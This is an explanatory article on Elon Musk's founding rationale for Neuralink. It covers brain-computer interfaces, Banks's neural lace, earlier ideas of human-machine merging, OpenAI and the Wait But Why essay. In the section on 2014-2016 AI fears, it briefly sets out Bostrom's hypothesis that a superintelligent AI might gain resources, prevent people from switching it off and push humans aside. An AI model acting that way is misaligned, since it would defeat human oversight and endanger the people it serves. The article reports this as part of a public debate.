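# Elon Musk's founding rationale for Neuralink as a hedge against AI risk

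## What is a neural lace, and who thought of merging with machines before Musk?

Neuralink is an American company that develops brain-computer interfaces, which are devices that record brain signals or stimulate the brain so that it can exchange information with a computer. Elon Musk, who also runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, founded it in 2016 with eight scientists and engineers. Its first product lets people with paralysis control a computer by thought, but Musk himself started the company because he expected artificial intelligence (AI) to surpass people. He argued that people should link their brains to computers so that AI would not dominate them or make them irrelevant.

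Little of this was new in 2016. Medical engineers had been connecting brains to machines for decades, novelists had imagined much closer connections, and a few scientists had proposed connecting the two as a defence against intelligent machines.

### Reading from the brain and writing to it

Nerve cells, or neurons, signal with brief electrical pulses. An electrode is a small conducting contact that can record those pulses from nearby cells, or stimulate the cells by delivering a current that makes them fire. Writing to the brain means stimulating it in this way. Reading from the brain means recording the pulses and then using a computer to decode them, which involves working out which patterns of firing go with which intentions.

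Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*, the blog essay that introduced the company in April 2017, explains decoding with the example of a paralysed person who wants to move a cursor. Surgeons place a chip four millimetres square, with 100 needle electrodes, in the motor cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that controls movement. The person's spinal cord no longer carries commands to the arm, but the cortex still sends them. Researchers ask the person to try moving the arm in different directions and at different speeds. Each neuron tends to respond most strongly to one kind of movement, so an attempt to move right might show up on 38 of the electrodes and an attempt to move left on a different 41 (the essay's numbers are illustrative). After enough attempts, the computer can match patterns to directions, and the person can move the cursor by trying to move the arm.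 Patients of BrainGate, an American research group, were doing this years before Neuralink existed, and one paralysed woman used the same kind of link to pick up a mug of coffee and drink from it.

The number of electrodes matters because the brain has so many neurons. Wait But Why estimates that the cortex has about 20 billion, or about 40,000 per cubic millimetre. An electrode must be within about 50 micrometres of a neuron, half the width of a human hair, to follow it individually. A hundred electrodes that each follow one cell therefore record one cortical neuron in 200 million. Methods that avoid surgery cover more of the brain in less detail. Electrodes on the scalp record a blurred average of millions or billions of cells, because bone conducts badly. A scanner that tracks blood flow covers the whole brain, but its smallest unit of volume contains tens of thousands of neurons, and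 its images lag behind brain activity by about a second.

Stimulating neurons is even harder than recording from them. Philip Sabes, a neuroscientist who left a tenured post to join Neuralink's founding team, told Wait But Why that a recorded pattern of brain activity can't be recreated by playing it back. Neurons constantly influence one another, and a pulse of current also activates cells around the intended one. His laboratory got around some of these problems by relying on the brain's ability to learn to treat an unfamiliar but consistent signal as a new sense.

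That capacity to adapt helps explain why crude devices work as well as they do. In a cochlear implant, a microphone on the ear picks up sound, a processor filters it, and a row of electrodes in the inner ear stimulates the auditory nerve. By Wait But Why's figures, matching the richness of natural hearing would take about 3,500 electrodes, and most implants have about 16. Deaf people can still follow speech and hold conversations with them. The Argus II, a retinal implant that American regulators approved in 2013, had 60 sensors, while the retina has around a million neurons. It let blind people see edges and patches of light, and simulations suggested that 600 to 1,000 electrodes would be enough for reading and recognising faces.

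In deep brain stimulation, which dates from the late 1980s, surgeons run only one or two wires into the brain, usually with four contacts on each, and connect them to a pacemaker-like unit in the chest. The pulses reduce the tremor of Parkinson's disease and the severity of some seizures, and the standard treatment delivers them without decoding brain signals.

A device with only a handful of electrodes can change a patient's life, but the number of electrodes limits how much detail it can convey. A machine meant to act on everything a person wanted would need far more detail than one that moves a cursor. The field also had little experience outside medicine in 2016. Surgeons implanted devices to treat impairments, so almost all the work aimed to restore lost functions rather than give healthy people new ones.

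### The lace in Banks's novels

The Scottish writer Iain M. Banks (1954–2013) set a series of novels in the Culture, an interstellar society without money or scarcity. Vastly intelligent machines called Minds run its ships and artificial worlds, where people live in comfort for as long as they like.

A neural lace is one of the implants these people can have. The Culture Wiki's *Neural lace*, a fan-written article that cites chapters of the novels, describes a general-purpose computer that grows from an implanted seed into a mesh of fine wires running through the brain. The wearer can use it to send speech and data, look things up, improve memory, see virtual screens and steer a spacecraft as if it were part of the body. After many years it can also produce a faithful copy of the wearer's mind. The plot of *Surface Detail* (2010) depends on this copying. According to the magazine Strange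 Horizons, a Culture ship has given the heroine, Lededje, a lace without her knowledge. When she dies, the lace sends her personality and memories to the nearest Culture ship, and she goes home in a new body to take her revenge.

Neuralink's stated long-term goal in 2017 was a whole-brain interface that would let essentially all of a brain's neurons communicate with the outside world. Wait But Why traced the concept loosely to Banks and called his lace "massless, volumeless". According to The Culture Wiki, though, a full lace in the novels adds just under half a per cent to the bulk of the brain, and a character who handles one finds it light and slippery.

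A bigger difference between the fiction and Musk's use of it is the lace's purpose. Everyone in the Culture can already talk to the Minds. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* describes the "terminals" that citizens keep with them at all times to ask questions, place orders and relay messages, and a lace does the same job from inside the head. Together with drugs from the wearer's own modified glands, it can raise the speed of awareness to something near an AI's, but it does not make the wearer a Mind's equal. The virtual worlds it opens are almost too much for a human to take in, yet they hold only a fraction of the complexity that Minds normally experience. An enemy who corrupts a lace may even be able to control the wearer.

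People in the Culture depend on the Minds' goodwill for their safety. Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, quote the journalist Timothy Cross, who wrote that the Minds are to humans what humans are to ants, and that they are mostly benevolent gods. Musk knows the books well. He has recommended two of them, and Boucher and McAvan note that he once described himself as a utopian anarchist of the kind Banks wrote about. But he added the idea of the lace as protection against superior machines, which in the novels are the ones protecting people.

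In 2015 the press began to use Banks's phrase for a real object. Charles Lieber's group at Harvard and its collaborators had made a flexible polymer mesh, with metal wiring and tiny electrodes, that could roll up inside a syringe. They injected it into the brains of mice, where it unrolled among the cells and recorded their activity. The advance was the mesh's softness, since stiff needles irritate the tissue around them and the signal tends to fade. The mesh looked something like Banks's lace but had almost none of its functions. It contained no computer and did not grow. It reached only the tissue around the injection site, and its wires had to lead out of the animal's head to laboratory equipment.

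### Licklider, Kurzweil and the idea of merging

Symbiosis, the word Musk later chose for his goal, entered computing in 1960 with *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, a paper by the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. Licklider (1960) took the word from biology, using the example of a fig tree that feeds an insect's larva while the insect pollinates the tree, so that neither can manage without the other. In 1957 he had recorded how he spent his working hours. About 85 per cent of what he considered thinking time went into getting ready to think, by finding information, plotting graphs or converting other people's measurements into comparable units. Computers could do most of this preparation. In the partnership he proposed, people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, and machines would do the routine work.

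Licklider wrote of coupling brains and computers "very tightly", but he had no implant in mind. The equipment he thought was missing included a desk surface on which person and computer could both write and draw, large wall displays, and a speech recogniser with a vocabulary of about 2,000 words. He anticipated Musk's complaint about the slowness of human communication when he called people "noisy, narrow-band devices", although he added that their nervous systems run very many channels in parallel. The speed mismatch that worried him most was that a large computer was too fast and too expensive to wait for one person, so he wanted many users to share it.

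Licklider saw symbiosis as an interim arrangement, not a defence against machines. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the brain at most of what it does, and he was content to concede them "dominance in the distant future". He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or 500.

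The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected the union of people and machines to be permanent rather than interim. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and in many talks since, he predicted that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and that in the 2030s microscopic robots in the brain's blood vessels would connect the cortex to computers elsewhere. Thought would then be partly biological and partly artificial. Only the artificial part would grow, and by the 2040s it would make up most of a person's intelligence. For Kurzweil, merging meant enlarging the self. He wrote about the dangers of AI, but he mostly treated it as the next stage of humanity and seldom as a rival to it.

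Some people before Musk did see machines as a rival. Kevin Warwick, a British engineer who had an electrode array implanted in a nerve of his arm in 2002, argued that people would need to become part machine to avoid being ruled by machines. In 2001, fifteen years before Neuralink was founded, Stephen Hawking had made a similar proposal that is very nearly the company's founding argument. He told a German magazine that people should quickly develop a direct connection between brain and computer, so that artificial brains would add to human intelligence rather than oppose it.

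### What people feared from AI in 2014 to 2016

Musk's version drew on an existing debate about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, popularized the term with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He reasoned that an AI as capable as its designers could help design a better one, which could then do the same, so AI might progress from human level to far beyond it in little time. High intelligence would not by itself give such a system humane goals. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, so even an AI with a harmless-sounding task could have reason to push people aside.

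Alignment is the problem of making an AI's goals and behaviour match what people want. If alignment fails badly enough, the result is a rogue AI, which pursues goals contrary to human interests and which people can no longer control. A separate fear is an AI monopoly, in which one person, company or government holds decisive AI power over everyone else. Solving alignment does not remove this danger, because an AI that faithfully obeys its owner makes the owner stronger. The remedies can also conflict, since distributing powerful AI widely works against a monopoly but gives more people the chance to build or release something they cannot control.

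These worries reached a wide public within about two years. In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory that openly aimed to build general-purpose AI. That December, Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for research to keep AI beneficial, and many leading researchers signed it. Then in March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, years sooner than many specialists had expected. No AI system of the time was close to superintelligence, but people were alarmed by the direction and speed of progress and by how few companies were leading it.

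Plenty of informed people thought worrying about AI was premature, including some who were keen on brain interfaces. One of them was Ramez Naam, who later gave the talk *Our Future Cyborg Brains* and published two posts in one week of May 2015. In the first, he asked whether AI was a threat and answered "Not anytime soon", partly because hardly anyone had an incentive to build the kind of AI people feared. In the second, he called the brain the final frontier of digital technology and wrote that scientists, entrepreneurs and DARPA, the American military's research agency, were all eager to reach it. Bostrom did fear AI, but he doubted that brain implants would do much to reduce the danger.

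## How did the idea become a company in 2016 and 2017?

Musk had worried about AI for about four years before he founded Neuralink. Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, traced the worry to 2012, when Musk met Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind. Musk told him that he was building rockets to reach Mars because a colony there might preserve human consciousness through a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list, since machines might become superintelligent and decide to dispose of people. Musk promptly invested $5 million in DeepMind so that he could monitor its work. Isaacson, Musk's biographer, wrote this a decade later with Musk's cooperation, but his account fits what Musk said publicly at the time. In 2014, as Shen (2017) recalled, Musk told CNBC that he had not invested for profit and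 liked to "keep an eye on what's going on with artificial intelligence".

### OpenAI, December 2015

Musk's efforts at first centred on who would own AI. In 2013 he argued about the technology with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. Page thought that machines surpassing people would simply be the next stage of evolution, and he accused Musk of favouring his own species. When Musk heard at the end of that year that Google planned to buy DeepMind, he tried to raise the money to stop the deal and told Hassabis that Page should not control the future of AI. The attempt failed. Page agreed to a safety council with Musk as a member, but it met only once. In May 2015 Musk suggested to President Barack Obama that the government regulate AI, and he came away thinking Obama understood the risk but would not act on it.

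He then turned to Sam Altman, a software entrepreneur, and over a small dinner they decided to found a non-profit AI laboratory called OpenAI. The founders published their plan on 11 December 2015. According to Fortune (2015), they meant to fund research for non-commercial uses, share it widely and spend up to $1 billion. Isaacson reports that Musk and Altman had discussed whether a few AI systems controlled by big corporations would be safer than many independent ones. They decided that many would be safer, because competing systems could act as checks on one another. Musk compared what he wanted to Linux, the free operating system whose code anyone can use and change.

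OpenAI was therefore mainly a response to the danger of an AI monopoly. If the plan worked, many people would own powerful AI, but they would be no more capable than before, and any of the systems might still outthink them. Isaacson writes that Musk also had in mind tying AI systems closely to individual people, so that each system would be an extension of somebody's will and would not go rogue and develop its own goals. This idea became, in Isaacson's words, "one of the rationales for Neuralink".

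### The Code Conference, June 2016

Musk described the idea on 1 June 2016 in an onstage interview at the Code Conference, an annual technology event in southern California. In the version given by Trusted Reviews, he began by saying that even in the "benign situation" with an extremely intelligent AI, the gap in intelligence would be so wide that people would resemble "a pet, or a house cat". He expressed a fear of depending on a superior mind, however kind. The citizens in Banks's novels are in roughly this position.

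The best solution Musk could think of was "an AI layer". Digital Trends' *Elon Musk thinks we should insert ‘neural laces’ into our brains* (2016) has the fullest quotation. A person already has a limbic system, the brain regions most involved in emotion and basic drives, and a cortex, which does most of the reasoning. Musk proposed adding a digital layer above the cortex, and later called it the digital tertiary layer. It would work with the rest of the person as the cortex already works with the limbic system.

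He added that people were already cyborgs because phones and the internet gave them new abilities, but that the speed of the connection limited them. "We're I/O bound – particularly output bound," he said, using the abbreviation for input and output. People take in a great deal through their senses, but they can only type or talk so quickly.

Musk thought the device would need direct contact with neurons in the cortex, but South China Morning Post's *Elon Musk calls for brain computers to avoid becoming pets to AI* quotes him as saying that this need not mean "chopping your skull off". He suggested that surgeons could insert it through the jugular vein, and that it would reach the neurons along the blood vessels that supply them. He still favoured using blood vessels in 2017, when he told Wait But Why that the least invasive device would go in through an artery, like a heart stent, and unfold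 inside the vessels. Neurons use so much energy, he said, that there is "basically a road network to every neuron". The prototype that his engineers showed in 2019 instead had very thin threads, which a surgical robot inserted directly into the brain.

Musk was more careful about his own role. "Somebody's got to do it," he said, and he thought he should if nobody else did. Trusted Reviews also quotes him saying "I'm not saying I will," which Digital Trends leaves out. Three days later, on 4 June, he sounded more committed. In a tweet that ScienceAlert reproduced, he called creating a neural lace "the thing that really matters for humanity to achieve symbiosis with machines".

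### Nine months without an announcement

Neuralink was founded on 21 June 2016, twenty days after the interview. The short gap suggests that Musk was already planning the company when he declined to promise one. In July the company registered in California as a "medical research" business, a description that did not mention AI.

Over the following months Musk hinted at progress but did not announce a company. In January 2017 he tweeted that he was preparing an announcement about the neural lace, according to Latin Post's *Elon Musk Latest Venture Called Neuralink To Link Brains With Computers* (2017). That month his representatives approached Pedram Mohseni and Randolph Nudo, two researchers who owned the rights to the name "NeuraLink". Mohseni, an electrical engineer at Case Western Reserve University, had been working on a brain chip to treat traumatic brain injury. They sold the name without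 knowing that Musk was the buyer, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Engineering's Pedram Mohseni talks about research on electronic brain chip* (2017).

On 13 February 2017, Mohammad Al Gergawi, a minister of the United Arab Emirates, interviewed Musk at the World Government Summit in Dubai. Musk called AI one of the most troubling questions facing civilisation, according to Newsweek. The summit's own account, *Elon Musk warns global governments about the future* (2017), shows that most of his advice was about policy. He told leaders from 139 countries that governments should watch AI closely, because researchers sometimes get so absorbed in their work that they miss its consequences. He expected automation to cause mass unemployment and thought a universal basic income would become unavoidable. He said it would be harder to give people a sense of meaning once nobody needed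 their labour.

Merging people and machines came up as one possible response. Musk said this was mostly a matter of bandwidth, the amount of information a channel carries per second. The Next Web's *Elon Musk is convinced we need to become machines* (2017) quotes his figures of a trillion bits per second for a computer and about 10 for a person. He said a high-bandwidth interface could help bring about a symbiosis of human and machine intelligence that "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem". The control problem is how to keep a very capable AI under human control. By the usefulness problem he meant that people might have nothing left to contribute, which was also his point about jobs and meaning. At the Code Conference he had stressed the gap in intelligence between people and AI. In Dubai he made the much larger suggestion that the same device might also keep AI under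 control.

Musk also talked to the journalist Maureen Dowd that February for an article on his fears about AI, which Vanity Fair published in the spring. Inverse's *Elon Musk Thinks We’re Four or Five Years From Neural Lace* reproduces the passage on brain implants. Dowd described an injectable mesh that would send data wirelessly from the brain to a person's devices, or to nearly unlimited computing power elsewhere. Musk repeated that people were already cyborgs, held back by slow fingers and speech, and estimated that a "meaningful partial-brain interface" was roughly four or five years away, which meant 2021 or 2022. Neuralink's first implant in a person, a medical device for a man with paralysis, came in January 2024.

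The Wall Street Journal revealed the company on 27 March 2017. Citing people familiar with the matter, it reported that Musk had launched Neuralink to implant tiny electrodes that might one day upload and download thoughts. *Elon Musk launches company to upload, download thoughts* (2017), a Reuters summary printed in Dawn, adds that he planned to pay for most of it himself. According to Latin Post's summary of the Journal report, the first products might be implants for epilepsy or severe depression, and the company was exploring an investment from Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture capital firm.

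Musk confirmed the story in a tweet. He admitted that it would be hard to find time for the company, as the BBC's *Elon Musk creates Neuralink brain electrode firm* noted, but gave the existential risk as his reason for going ahead. On 20 April the Wait But Why essay set out the plan at length. Winkler (2017), in *Elon Musk Lays Out Plans to Meld Brains and Computers*, reported the same day that Musk would be chief executive and that the electrodes would first treat brain conditions and later help protect humanity from domination by machines. Three days later, Musk summed up the goal on Twitter as "to avoid AI becoming other" (quoted in Shen).

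### Musk's motive and the founders' motives

Musk's own motive is fairly clear. He connected brain interfaces with the danger from AI three weeks before the company existed, again in Dubai, and again when he confirmed the company's existence. Isaacson's later account agrees, though his phrase "one of the rationales" allows for others. Musk also wanted to treat disease, and he was plainly attracted by the powers an implant might give healthy people. According to Fortune, he saw medicine as a first step towards a device that people without disabilities would widely adopt.

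It is harder to say how far Musk's eight co-founders shared his reasons. Most of them had been working on brain interfaces or closely related problems before he asked them to join. Max Hodak, a biomedical engineer, became president. Benjamin Rapoport was a neurosurgeon, Philip Sabes and Timothy Gardner were neuroscientists, and Paul Merolla designed computer chips. Vanessa Tolosa made flexible electrodes, and Tim Hanson had worked on ways of getting such electrodes into the brain. Dongjin Seo had led the design of "neural dust", sensors about as wide as a human hair that would sit in the cortex and communicate by ultrasound.

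In 2017 the team talked to Wait But Why mostly about engineering and medicine. One member, unnamed in the essay, said that he and his colleagues were dreamers and that science fiction had drawn many of them into the field. But they were reluctant to talk about the distant future, which the essay attributes to Musk having built the team around concrete results. Rapoport thought the move from handmade electrodes to ones produced with chip-making methods was the first sign that brain interfaces might improve as steadily as computer chips had. Sabes compared the company's plans to cochlear implants, deep brain stimulation and early trials of chips to restore sight, and he couldn't see why the public found the idea so alarming.

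Sabes did mention AI, but as an encouraging example. He argued that Neuralink's engineers did not need to understand the brain fully before connecting it to a computer, and that what they built would teach scientists more about it, much as AlphaGo had taught the best Go players new strategies. He and others who joined Neuralink may have accepted Musk's argument without repeating it to a journalist, but their recorded comments give other reasons for doing the work, and those reasons would have been enough without any danger from AI.

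The later departures followed the same pattern. Rapoport left in 2018 and afterwards said that concerns about patient safety had been a major reason. He then founded Precision Neuroscience, which places electrodes on the surface of the brain without penetrating the tissue. Hodak left in 2021 and started another neurotechnology company, Science. According to Contrary Research, which studies private companies, most of the founding team had left by then, citing the demanding pace and differing priorities. None of these accounts mentions a dispute about whether implants would protect people from AI.

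Musk was also rarely around to press the argument on his staff. Kahn and Vanian (2022), in *Neuralink's leader suddenly departed last year*, reported that Tesla and SpaceX took up most of his time and that former employees rarely saw him at the offices. He had told Wait But Why that he would be chief executive, but in 2018 the company's records listed Jared Birchall, who ran Musk's family office, in that role. Musk's absence is weak evidence about his motives, since he was running two other large companies, but it does suggest that Hodak and the scientists shaped the employees' daily work more than Musk's thinking about superintelligence did.

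Musk's main contribution was money. By 2019 Neuralink had raised $158 million, $100 million of it from him. The founders could have kept studying brain interfaces in universities and small companies without him, but few investors in 2016 would have funded a whole-brain interface with no near-term product. AI risk therefore explains the size and timing of the funding better than it explains why the scientists wanted to do the work.

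### Kernel, a rival without the hedge

Bryan Johnson also founded a brain-implant company, Kernel, in 2016, but for different reasons than Musk. Johnson, who had sold his payments company, Braintree, for $800 million in 2013, wanted to build devices that could read from the brain and write to it. The Economist (2018) reported that Kernel had $100 million to spend on neurotechnology, the same amount that Musk had put into Neuralink by 2019. Kernel's first project was an implant to restore memory, based on research by Theodore Berger, a biomedical engineer at the University of Southern California. Like Neuralink's founders, Johnson expected to begin with patients and move on to healthy people.

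Johnson also wrote about AI, but he treated it mostly as a partner for people. He argued that investors were putting large sums into artificial intelligence while neglecting human intelligence, and he wanted to expand what the mind could do. That goal did not depend on when superintelligence might arrive or on how much bandwidth a person would need to keep up with it. Within a few years he gave up on implants and developed a helmet that measures brain activity from outside the skull, but he could still say he was pursuing his original aim. Musk could not have made the same change, because the symbiosis he described needed far more bandwidth than any helmet could provide.

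## What does the essay that introduced Neuralink say?

Musk left it to Tim Urban, who writes long, illustrated explanations on his blog Wait But Why, to explain why he wanted such a close link between people and computers. Urban's essay on Neuralink, which is 38,000 words long by his own count, is the fullest record of Musk's reasoning at the time. It mixes that reasoning with an introduction to neuroscience and a good deal of speculation by Urban and others.

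### How Urban came to write it

Musk had already invited Urban to write about his other companies. Urban interviewed him in 2015 and wrote long posts on Tesla, SpaceX, and how Musk thinks. In *Elon Musk Wants Us All To Be Cyborgs*, a conversation with the critic Virginia Heffernan published by Next Big Idea Club, Urban recalled that Musk's chief of staff, Sam Teller, offered him the same access a year later to a new company working on brain interfaces.

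Urban published the essay six weeks after he first heard of the company, so he must have known about it before the Wall Street Journal revealed its existence on 27 March. He met Musk and seven of the founding team several times, and also talked to about a dozen neuroscientists and to Ramez Naam, who had doubted in 2015 that AI was a threat.

After the Journal's story, Musk promised on Twitter that a full explanation would appear on the blog in about a week, but it took three and a half weeks. Doug Hill, who reviewed the essay on his blog The Question Concerning Technology (2017), complained that it had taken nearly eight weeks. The essay became Neuralink's public introduction because the company had published almost nothing about itself and Musk had directed people to the blog.

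When Heffernan asked, Urban said that he had never taken money from Musk and that Musk had never offered any. There was no contract and no promise of secrecy. The company read the essay before publication, but only to catch errors and proprietary information, and according to Urban nobody asked him to make it more flattering. He also said he probably wouldn't have written about Neuralink if he had planned to be very critical of it, because he doesn't enjoy writing about companies that don't impress him.

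### The Colossus and the brain

Part 1 starts 600 million years ago with the nerves of the jellyfish and continues to the present through language, writing, printing and the internet. Each invention let people store and share more of what they had learned. Urban argues that even Einstein could not have invented the bow and arrow if he had grown up alone in the woods, but a tribe that passes its discoveries down the generations can. Once mass printing had pooled the world's knowledge, humanity began to function like a single organism, which he calls the Human Colossus. The economy gives it one motive, to create value, which it does mostly by inventing better technology.

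In Urban's metaphor, nobody is in charge of the Colossus, so nobody can tell it to stop. It has already handed physical labour to factory machines and calculation to computers, and Urban expects it to build machines that think, because no invention would be worth more. Musk had come to a similar view by 2017. In 2015 he had told Urban, "My honest opinion is that we shouldn't build it," but he had since decided that his warnings were having no effect and that he would have to help develop AI in a good way. A reader who accepts the metaphor has therefore accepted one of Musk's premises, that superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does, long before the essay describes his plan.

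Some of the essay's details are imprecise. To explain why innovation sped up in cities, Urban cites Metcalfe's law, which holds that a network's value is proportional to the square of its number of users. For 20 people, that square is 400. Urban instead counts the possible conversation groups among them and gets 1,048,555, which is the number of ways to choose two or more people out of *n*, or 2ⁿ − *n* − 1.

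Part 2 describes the brain. Urban portrays the limbic system as an impulsive monkey and the cortex as a rational adult, which prepares the reader for Musk's idea of adding a third, digital layer. The cortex is two millimetres thick and would unfold into a square about 48 centimetres across. Scientists know how a single neuron fires and roughly what each large region does, but they understand little of what happens between those two scales. Jeff Lichtman, a neuroscientist at Harvard, tells his students that if everything they need to know about the brain were a mile, science would have covered about three inches.

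Part 3 describes the existing recording methods and medical implants, and some of the field's history. In 1969 Eberhard Fetz wired a single neuron in a monkey's brain to a dial and gave the monkey a banana-flavoured pellet when the dial moved. The monkey learned to fire the neuron on purpose. Much later, Miguel Nicolelis linked two rats over the internet. A rat in Brazil could see which of two levers would produce a treat, and a rat in the United States, which couldn't see this, received signals from the first rat's motor cortex. The second rat chose correctly 64 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

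Urban compares these devices to the Pilot ACE, a 1950 computer, and asks the reader to imagine the equivalent of an iPhone. The comparison assumes that brain interfaces will improve as computers did, though he concedes in Part 4 that they had been improving much more slowly.

### How a Musk company is supposed to work

Part 4 turns to Neuralink and begins with a formula Urban worked out while writing about Tesla and SpaceX. Musk first picks a change that would improve humanity's chances of a good future. He assumes it will happen quickly only if a whole industry works on it, which companies will do only if it is profitable. Urban compares an industry that hasn't taken off to a pile of logs without a match, the match being some missing piece of engineering. Musk founds a company to produce it, and the company sells something useful in the meantime to cover its costs.

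SpaceX is the clearest example. It launches satellites for customers, which funds the company and lets its engineers test their latest work. The innovation meant to set off wider change is a rocket that can land and fly again, which Urban expected to cut the cost of space travel by about 99 per cent. Once travel to Mars was cheap enough, other businesses would find reasons to go there, and humanity would end up with a second planet as insurance. Tesla had already shown part of the pattern. Urban writes that no major carmaker had an electric model when Tesla released its first car, and nine years later almost all of them did.

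Neuralink's business was to make and sell brain interfaces. Musk told Urban that the first product would help with "certain severe brain injuries (stroke, cancer lesion, congenital)" and would reach the market in about four years, or around 2021. Income from medical devices would fund research into better ones. Eventually the research would produce a breakthrough, other companies would rush to enter the field, and together they would reach the goal of a whole-brain interface. Urban's diagram includes a box for the result of reaching that goal. He marks it with a question mark until Part 6, where he fills it in with the danger from AI.

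The formula explains how a company with such an ambition could spend years treating patients. It also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the company still has that ambition. If every medical product counts as a step towards protection from AI, a Neuralink that had kept Musk's original purpose would look much like one that had quietly become an ordinary medical company, at least for a long time.

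Urban was also less sure of this case than of the others. He could name the advance that would trigger wider change in cars and rockets, but not in brain technology. He thought asking the Neuralink team to name it was like asking someone in 1760 exactly which improvement to the steam engine would set off the Industrial Revolution.

### Bandwidth, implantation and the other hurdles

Urban thought bandwidth was one of the two biggest obstacles. No human brain had ever held more than a couple of hundred electrodes at once, and the best equipment could follow about 500 neurons. The Neuralink team said that recording a million neurons simultaneously could change the world, and Urban had also heard that 100,000 would be enough for many useful devices. He thought the real breakthrough would be a way of making electrodes that let the number of recorded neurons grow as fast as the number of transistors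 on a chip.

The other obstacle was implantation. Few healthy people will have their skull opened to get a better connection to their computer, and even if they would, there are too few neurosurgeons and the operations cost too much. Musk wanted an automated machine, similar to those used for laser eye surgery. Urban estimated that the team said "non-invasive" or "non-invasively" about 42 times in his conversations with them.

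He lists several further problems. An implant for everyday use would have to be wireless, so it would need to amplify, digitise and compress its signals inside the skull and draw its power from outside. It would have to last for decades in soft, shifting tissue that tends to cover foreign objects with scars. A million electrodes of the kind then in use would be the size of a baseball.

Even a perfect device would leave the problem of interpreting its recordings. Matching a few firing patterns to a few commands is enough to control a cursor, but Urban did not think it would work for millions of signals. He expected that machines would have to learn to interpret them because people never could. That would take a large advance in machine learning, so Neuralink's protection against AI would depend on much better AI.

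Urban dismissed some other obstacles. Americans told the Pew Research Center that brain implants worried them even more than gene editing did. He expected them to get used to the idea, as they had with laser eye surgery, which grew from 20,000 operations a year to two million in two decades. He also thought Neuralink was lucky to have no opponents like the oil companies or established carmakers.

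### The wizard hat and its dangers

Part 5 imagines life after the breakthrough. Urban calls the whole-brain interface a "wizard hat" because of the powers it would give its wearer, who could communicate wirelessly with computers, remote data centres and anyone else who had one. Musk contributed the idea of "consensual telepathy", in which two people would exchange concepts without turning them into words. He mostly talked about how fast and precise communication could become.

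Many of the more colourful predictions came from Urban, Naam and Moran Cerf, a neuroscientist and friend of Urban's. A hiker could share the view, the breeze and the smell of the trees with her husband at home. A surgeon could feel a mechanical scalpel as an eleventh finger. People could enjoy the taste of cake while eating something healthier, or look up a fact and simply know it. Naam thought it would be a very long time, if ever, before people could download an understanding of *Moby Dick* as if they had read it.

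The essay then describes four dangers. Trolls and extremists would have new ways to spread hatred and find recruits. The device could crash, and a person's head, unlike a computer, can't be replaced. Hackers could steal thoughts, memories and whatever the wearer saw or heard. Worst of all, hackers could insert thoughts, so that someone might vote for a candidate or join a terrorist group without knowing that the wish came from outside.

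These dangers undercut a reassurance Musk gives earlier in the same part. When Urban asked whether everyone would be able to read his thoughts, Musk said that nothing would leave a person's head unless that person willed it. That is true only if nobody has hacked the device. The hackers Urban describes are all human, and he does not ask what a hostile AI might do with access to billions of brains.

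Hill counted 321 words on these dangers. Urban answers that new technology always harms many people but nearly always helps many more. He points out that cars and planes kill over a million people a year, yet hardly anyone would go back to horses and sailing ships. He expects a large "brain security" industry to emerge and deal with the attackers. As Hill noticed, this is an odd argument for a company meant to stop a technology from enslaving people. Urban himself argues in Part 6 that the usual rules may not apply to AI. If so, past experience may also be a poor guide to connecting AI to people's brains.

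### What Urban believed and what he took on trust

Part 6 explains that Musk wanted the wizard hat because he thought a close enough link would make AI part of people rather than a rival. Urban admits to having trouble with this idea. At first he could only picture an AI as a voice in his head or a partner in thinking, which would still be separate from him. The idea "suddenly clicked" one night while he was rereading Musk's quotations, but when he tried to explain it to a friend the next day, he left them both confused. He describes himself as somewhere between deeply believing it and taking Musk's word for it, and adds, "I go back and forth." He leans towards Musk's view because of Musk's record, reasoning that a man who knows how to colonise Mars deserves a careful hearing.

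Success with rockets is weak evidence about whether an implanted AI would feel like part of a person, or whether people would be safer if it did. But Urban's candour makes the essay more useful as a source. He prints long passages of Musk's words and usually makes clear where his explanation of them begins. Since the company checked the text for accuracy and Musk never disowned it, those passages are good evidence of what Musk thought in spring 2017, but much weaker evidence that he was right. Although Urban pressed Musk on whether the interface would be enough, he brought in nobody to argue against the plan. Naam would have been a suitable critic, but Urban quotes him only on brain implants and how long they might take.

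### How people received it

Many of the blog's readers were delighted, and some called the essay a masterpiece in their comments. An article from the World Economic Forum (2017) recommended it as a "brilliant 36,400-word explainer". On a forum for Tesla owners, the opening post of *The Neuralink Master Thread* urged everyone to read it before joining the discussion.

News organisations treated the essay as a company announcement. On 21 April, Toh (2017), in *Elon Musk Outlines His Mission to Link Human Brains With Computers*, reported Musk's plan for a product to treat brain injuries within about four years, citing the interview with Urban. Three days later, Fortune's video debate *Elon Musk's Neuralink* (2017) omitted the medical limit and said the company would bring a commercial brain-machine interface to market in about four years.

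Antonio Regalado, a biomedicine editor, was an early critic of the essay. In MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don't Believe It*, he complained that the long essay never explained how Musk would do any of this. He saw "just a dotted line" between the crude recordings of the day and the wizard hat. He also called the timelines "pure malarkey". Musk had forecast that people without disabilities could use the device in eight to ten years, but NeuroPace, which makes an epilepsy implant, had needed 16 years to win approval for seriously ill patients.

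Most of the neuroscientists and entrepreneurs Regalado contacted declined to comment because there were no technical details to discuss. Several, however, thought Musk's money and nerve might be what the field needed to move beyond the laboratory. Regalado also found one part of the vision less fanciful than it sounded, since existing devices already worked better when a computer completed the user's intention, for example by finishing a half-typed word.

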